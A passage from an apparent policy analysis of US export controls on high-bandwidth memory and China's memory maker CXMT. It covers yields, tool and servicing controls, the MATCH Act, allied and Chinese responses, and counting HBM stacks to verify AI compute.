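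CXMT needs a higher price because more of its stacks fail. If the threefold figure assumes a yield of 70%, CXMT would need about $80 per GB at a yield of 40%, and almost $130 at 25%. Chinese buyers might pay that, since smuggled HBM3E costs even more. At $80 per GB, the memory in a 96 GB Huawei 950DT would cost about $7,700, roughly a fifth of the $37,000 that, according to Reuters, Huawei was quoting for the chip in September 2026. The export control could therefore let CXMT profit from HBM at yields that would lose money in an open market.

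The control will probably become harder to maintain when the shortage ends, which on current forecasts will not happen before 2028. Cheaper DRAM will then make HBM a better use of CXMT's wafers, and CXMT will probably have higher yields by that time. The Korean makers may also have memory to spare at about the same time.

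## Proposals to tighten the controls and to use memory in AI agreements

The December 2024 rule restricts China's access to foreign HBM and to some of the machines for making it. The limits on machines matter more as CXMT improves, because China won't need to import HBM if it can make enough good HBM itself. Most proposals for tightening the controls therefore concern Chinese production. HBM could also be useful in AI governance, because governments could count it to check how many AI chips the world is building.

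### Tool controls at each production step

Epoch AI lists the tools a Chinese company needs to stack dies, who sells each tool and which export controls apply to it. It compiled the list for hybrid bonding, but making today's HBM takes most of the same steps.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home countries | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
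| Lining and filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Japan | Few restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic, KLA and others | Mainly Japan and the United States | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group, 3M and others | Germany, Austria, United States | No |
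| Hybrid bonding of whole wafers | EV Group | Austria | No |
| Hybrid bonding of single dies | Besi, Applied Materials | Netherlands, United States | No |
| Inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | United States, Israel | No |

The table understates the American restrictions on CXMT, because US suppliers need a licence to send almost anything to a Chinese factory that makes advanced DRAM. The larger gaps in the controls are foreign machines and separate packaging plants, which may not count as advanced factories. CXMT is opening one such plant in Shanghai.

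CXMT has probably stockpiled enough tools to last through 2026 or 2027, so a new control would mainly affect its growth in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity that year from 55,000 wafers a month to 100,000. If a control held it at 55,000 for another year, its capacity at the end of 2028 would be 45% lower than planned. With the formula from the first section and fourfold yearly growth in computing power, the delay to Chinese AI would be

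ln(100/55) / ln 4 = 0.43 years

or about five months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the calculation assumes that Chinese HBM alone limits the number of chips and that yields stay the same. If CXMT raised its yield from 40% to 70% in the meantime, it would make up almost all of the lost output.

### Adding CXMT to the Entity List

AI Frontiers argues that the US government should put CXMT on the Entity List. The government left it off in December 2024 after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security was reportedly considering the listing again, but it seems to have shelved the idea during trade talks with China.

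CXMT is on a different list, the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies, which mainly limits business with the Pentagon. CXMT sued on 28 August 2026 to be removed from it. According to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), a compliance lawyer said the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to label a company military. Wang (2026) links the lawsuit to CXMT's hopes of selling more memory abroad during the shortage in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*.

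An ordinary Entity List entry would extend the licence requirement to all the American parts, chemicals and software that CXMT buys, including those for its older production lines. It would not cover most machines that Tokyo Electron makes in Japan. The stricter entry that XMC received can cover foreign machines, but Japanese and Dutch companies are generally exempt. Washington would have to either persuade Japan to restrict its own sales or revoke the exemption itself. AI Frontiers recommends revoking it only as a last resort. Japan would find it hard to copy the American measure because its law gives the government less power to restrict sales to a particular company.

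Without Japan's participation, a listing would probably slow CXMT's expansion by months rather than stop it. YMTC grew after its own listing, and CXMT has already lost its American maintenance staff.

In November 2026 Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on CXMT in the American market (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). A ban would reduce CXMT's profits from ordinary DRAM, but it could also backfire, since CXMT might use the freed wafers to make HBM.

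### Bonding and inspection machines

AI Frontiers also proposes controls on hybrid bonders, on the machines that measure how well layers line up, and on plasma tools for cutting wafers.

A control on hybrid bonders would have little effect on Chinese HBM for several years. CXMT's HBM3E does not need them, and the leading makers do not expect to need them until stacks reach about 20 dies. The control would affect Huawei's plan to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stacking to begin in 2030.

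Chinese companies are already buying bonding machines. Besi, the leading maker of hybrid bonders for single dies, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Those sales include other equipment, so they are only a rough sign of demand for hybrid bonders. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. A control imposed now would stop China from stockpiling more foreign machines, but it would also give Naura several years to improve before Chinese HBM makers need the technology.

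Today's HBM is made with simpler bonders that join solder bumps with heat, and Hanmi of South Korea has been the main supplier. A control on these machines would have a faster effect. South Korea is not among the 33 countries exempt from the American rule on foreign tools, so the United States could probably impose the control without a new Korean law. But this would risk a dispute with South Korea, whose companies make most of the world's HBM.

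Inspection tools also matter now, because engineers need them to find the faults that lower yields. CXMT's HBM3E yield is between 25% and 40%, and raising it to 70% would roughly double or triple output from the same wafers. Two of the three main suppliers are American, and the third, Camtek, is from Israel, which is not exempt from US export controls. The United States could therefore restrict these tools with less help from allies than it would need for bonders. New restrictions would add only Camtek's machines and Chinese plants that the existing rules do not cover, and it is hard to say how much they would slow the rise in yields.

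### Servicing machines that China already has

American companies are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance. Some experts think a ban on this work would disable the machines within a year.

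ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop so quickly. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and hired locally, and many work for subcontractors. If ASML left, the chipmakers could hire them directly. Replacement parts would be harder to get. A DUV lithography machine, for example, needs a new laser from time to time, usually from Gigaphoton of Japan or ASML's subsidiary Cymer. But a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of many parts are already on sale.

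Chinese etching and deposition machines are close to good enough, although Chinese toolmakers could not replace whole fleets at once. ASML's best DUV machines have no Chinese replacement, so a servicing ban could do the most damage in lithography. YMTC's recovery is weak evidence against this risk, because the company lost only its American engineers and could still turn to Dutch and Japanese ones.

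Even a large fall in CXMT's output would not necessarily reduce its HBM production, because HBM takes only 9% of its wafers in 2026 and about 20% in 2028. If breakdowns cut the number of wafers by a third, CXMT could make less ordinary DRAM and keep all its HBM. It would lose a great deal of money, and whether it accepted the loss would depend on political pressure to supply Huawei. SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, has less slack, so a servicing ban would probably limit China's production of logic dies before it limited HBM.

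### Notice periods and smuggling

Chinese companies bought millions of stacks between the announcement of the 2024 rule and its compliance deadline. AI Frontiers wants future controls to take effect with almost no notice, even if allies have not yet agreed to them. American law allows this. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) that it can issue final export rules without first asking for public comment.

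The cost of a notice period depends on how fast buyers can stockpile. If they buy at *m* times their normal rate for *n* months, they build up

*R* = (*m* − 1) × *n*

months of extra supply. At three times the normal rate, five months' notice gives them ten months of extra supply, and ten months' notice gives them twenty. For machines and parts, that could cancel much of the delay that a new control was meant to cause. In practice, toolmakers cannot always triple their deliveries, and a machine bought early still wears out.

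The proposal to pay whistleblowers needs only the approval of Congress and the president. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would reward people who report export violations, with money from the resulting fines. AI Frontiers also supports raising the Bureau's budget by 60%, to $303 million.

These measures would probably reduce Huawei's output only slightly. Epoch AI roughly estimates that newly smuggled HBM will go into 80,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Those chips account for about 8% of the total memory bandwidth, so even stopping all HBM smuggling would reduce Huawei's decode capacity by less than a tenth. But better enforcement is cheap, gives China little reason to retaliate and could also expose the smuggling of finished AI chips.

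### The bills in Congress

ChinaTalk notes that the government has made no substantial change to its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024. In November 2026, the Bureau tightened its rules on AI chips rented or diverted abroad. Congress has taken up equipment controls in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act.

The bill would write the existing American controls into law and press allies to match them. Its first versions, from spring 2026, restricted Chinese companies by name. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* counts five, and Manufacturing Dive says the targets include the factories of CXMT, YMTC and the chipmaker Hua Hong. The bill would therefore have much of the effect of adding CXMT to the Entity List, and it could also cover machines and servicing from Japan and the Netherlands.

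The details have changed several times. The original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), required new American rules within 150 days. In June a congressman from Washington state, Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a version with a slower process:

1. Within 90 days, officials identify the machines that China cannot make in large numbers at a comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
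2. They ask allied governments to control those machines and to require licences for servicing them.
3. After 240 days, they tell Congress which allies have complied. The government can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. For any ally that has not complied, the United States applies its own controls to that country's machines.

This version would expire after five years and would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. The deadlines could give Chinese buyers up to ten months' notice. Because of the risk of stockpiling, the text requires officials who use the extension to explain what they are doing to prevent it.

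By December, negotiators wanted to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills to Congress's annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require ways of tracking exported chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The version of the MATCH Act under discussion gave allies 150 days, and it would require companies such as ASML to get a licence for servicing instead of banning it.

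Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If the act passes and allows servicing under licence, its effect will depend on how many licences the government grants.

The Affiliates Rule, which covers subsidiaries of listed companies, is also on hold until 10 January 2027, after the Bureau extended its suspension. The rule would affect CXMT only if the government first listed the company, and it would then also cover any subsidiary that ran CXMT's packaging plant.

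### Allied governments and Chinese retaliation

The Netherlands openly opposes the MATCH Act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far", according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). He said the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it passed. About a fifth of ASML's revenue comes from China. The European Commission also objects to controls that one ally imposes on the others. Still, the Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023 and introduced its own controls on ASML's machines later that year.

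Japan has at least as much to lose, since its companies sell machines for nearly every step in making HBM. Its lobbying for Tokyo Electron has already helped keep CXMT off the Entity List. South Korea's interests are mixed. Samsung and SK Hynix would benefit if CXMT fell behind, and in the present shortage they lose few sales by obeying the HBM control. But they depend on imported machines for their factories in China, so the exemption for foreign-owned factories matters a lot to them.

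ChinaTalk compares the bill with President Reagan's 1982 attempt to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that allies are less likely to defy the United States now, because it has been negotiating over chip tools for years and their objections are mainly commercial. The pipeline case still shows that a control on an ally's companies can fail if the ally tells them to ignore it.

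China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, motors and other components. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for seven of these metals, including two that are important for high-performance magnets. In October 2025, China announced controls on five more and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign chips.

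China suspended the October measures after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now runs to 10 January 2027. The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends at the same time. China has also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A separate suspension of restrictions on other critical minerals lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

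The threat is credible because it seems to have worked before. The US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, and the commerce secretary described this as part of a trade deal that also covered rare-earth magnets. China can also apply pressure without a new rule by issuing licences for the seven metals more slowly. In July 2026 Beijing condemned the three export-control measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

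ChinaTalk suggests that a law from Congress might provoke a milder response from Beijing than a presidential decision, because the president could tell Chinese negotiators that the White House had no control over the law. But it acknowledges that Beijing might not care who was responsible.

### The case against tightening

Critics of tighter controls doubt that the extra delay is worth the cost. Toolmakers would lose revenue, including from servicing, which can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income, and would have less to spend on new machines. American toolmakers complain instead that they lost this business years ago while foreign rivals kept it. They could therefore gain from a rule that treated everyone alike, though they would gain more from one that let them return to the business.

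Another objection is that controls create customers for Chinese toolmakers. This objection is strongest for etching and deposition machines, where Chinese companies can nearly match foreign ones. Banning sales of these machines might delay CXMT by a year or two and leave Naura and AMEC with larger sales and more experience. The objection is weaker for lithography, because Chinese chipmakers have wanted a domestic supplier for years and still do not have a good enough one. The June version of the MATCH Act partly addresses the objection by concentrating on machines that China cannot yet make in volume.

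The estimated benefit is also modest, since holding CXMT back for a year would delay Chinese AI by at most about five months. An open dispute with the Netherlands or Japan could lose the United States the cooperation it needs for the lithography controls. Measures that need little allied help, such as whistleblower rewards and limits on inspection tools, offer more benefit relative to their drawbacks. A servicing ban could do more damage to Chinese chipmaking as a whole, but it depends most on cooperation from the governments that oppose it.

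### HBM as a way of governing computing power

Researchers have proposed governing AI through computing power because, unlike algorithms or data, it depends on physical goods. They usually give four reasons: few companies supply the chips, governments can detect large concentrations of them, the chips are easy to count, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Not all four apply equally well to HBM.

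The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is more concentrated than that of almost any other component, although China's tiny share is growing. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia gets 44% of the world's HBM in 2028 and Huawei gets 4%. Adding the Chinese HBM that goes to other chip designers brings China's share to about 6%.

HBM is also easy to count because it comes in standard units of known capacity. Nearly all of it goes into AI chips and similar processors. Counts of advanced logic wafers are less informative about AI chip production because most of those wafers become phones and other products.

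Finished memory is harder to detect. A memory factory is impossible to hide, but a stack covers only about a square centimetre, and thousands would fit in a suitcase. An inspector can find a data centre by its power use but cannot see the memory inside its chips from outside the building.

The United States has shown that it can keep most Korean HBM out of China as long as South Korean companies cooperate. This power to exclude shrinks as CXMT's output grows, and it will be harder to use when Samsung has unsold memory again.

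### Counting stacks at three makers

Suppose SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron reported every stack they delivered. The number of AI chips built would be

*N* = (*S* − *L*) / *n*

where *S* is the number of stacks delivered, *L* the number still in storage or lost in packaging, and *n* the number in each chip. World supply in 2026 is roughly 3.2 billion GB. If the average stack holds 36 GB, that is about 89 million stacks, enough for 11 million chips with eight stacks each, before losses.

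To estimate computing power from a count of chips, inspectors would need to know which chip each memory stack went into, because chips differ in how many operations they do per gigabyte. A version of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra with 256 GB, for example, would do about three times as many per gigabyte as the B300. Inspectors could get this information from the packaging companies, which are also few, by matching the stacks that arrive with the chips that leave.

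The December 2024 rule already includes a small version of this system, which requires sellers to report unexplained losses of more than 1% on some sales of older HBM. The same tolerance would be far too loose for the whole world, because 1% of 89 million stacks is 890,000, enough for 111,000 chips. If these chips matched the average Nvidia chip of 2026, they would equal about 430,000 H100s. That is half of Huawei's output for the year, and 43 times the 10,000 H100s that could pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro in four weeks.

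Inspectors would have to track individual memory stacks by serial number and examine failed packages before they were destroyed. Otherwise a company could hide working chips by reporting them as packaging failures.

Even a perfect count at the three makers would leave out a lot:

- **Chinese HBM.** The count would miss CXMT and XMC unless China let inspectors in.
- **Chips without HBM.** The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's chips in 2026 and about 43% of their computing power. An agreement that limited only HBM would encourage more designs like it.
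- **Chips that already exist.** If total computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the share built before counting began falls to 1/*g*^*t* after *t* years. At the latest growth rate of 2.6, it would be 38% after one year and 6% after three.
- **Use after sale.** A stack count cannot show who is using a chip or whether it is training a model or answering customers.

The problem of existing chips would be worst under an agreement to slow AI development. If countries stopped expanding their computing power, the uncounted chips would remain a large share of the total until they wore out. The parties would have to declare their existing chips and let inspectors check them.

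Tracking chips after sale requires other tools. The Chip Security Act would require a location check, inventory or inspection for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version lets the government choose a single method and calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would give cheaters time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The bill also allows up to a year before its first requirements take effect. A count of memory stacks would make inspections more useful by showing how many chips should exist.

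Counting HBM at the three makers would mostly reveal the computing power of the United States and its partners, who use nearly all of the HBM those companies produce. This could make the idea more attractive to China, which would get reliable figures on American chip production. China would have to offer something similar in return, and inspection there is still practical because only CXMT and XMC would need to be covered. It will be harder if several more Chinese companies start making HBM by 2030, as Epoch AI expects.

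### Lasting denial or time for an agreement

The United States could keep HBM from China for as long as possible, or offer to relax the control in exchange for limits on AI that both countries could verify. The choice depends partly on how quickly the control loses its effect. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. This ratio halves about every nine months. It will probably fall more slowly later, because Chinese output is starting from almost nothing.

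Supporters of lasting denial can argue that even a shrinking advantage is useful. Each year of scarce memory leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips, and the lithography controls will still limit each chip's performance after China has enough HBM. Giving up the memory control would be hard to reverse, since no one can take back stacks that Huawei has put into chips. On this view, the existing shortage is worth more than a promise to accept inspections.

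An agreement is more likely while China still badly wants foreign memory. Its stockpile is nearly gone, CXMT's yields are low, and Chinese negotiators have asked for the control to be relaxed. By 2028 CXMT may be making tens of millions of stacks a year, which would make an offer of Korean HBM worth much less to China. If American leaders want to trade the control for an agreement, they should try within about two years. To have verification ready in that time, they would need to start developing it now, whether or not China has agreed to talk.

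The two approaches are compatible for a while, because the control is worth trading only while it is in place. They conflict when a measure makes the restrictions hard to lift. The MATCH Act would do this for chipmaking machines by writing the controls into law, although the June version would expire after five years. It would leave the HBM ban as a regulation, which a president could still relax as part of a deal.

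Such a deal could release the memory in instalments. For example, South Korean companies might deliver a three-month supply of HBM and send the next shipment only after inspectors had accounted for the last. If China broke the agreement, it would keep one shipment but lose any later ones. This would work only while China needed the next shipment more than it wanted to escape the inspections, so this approach too depends on CXMT's progress.
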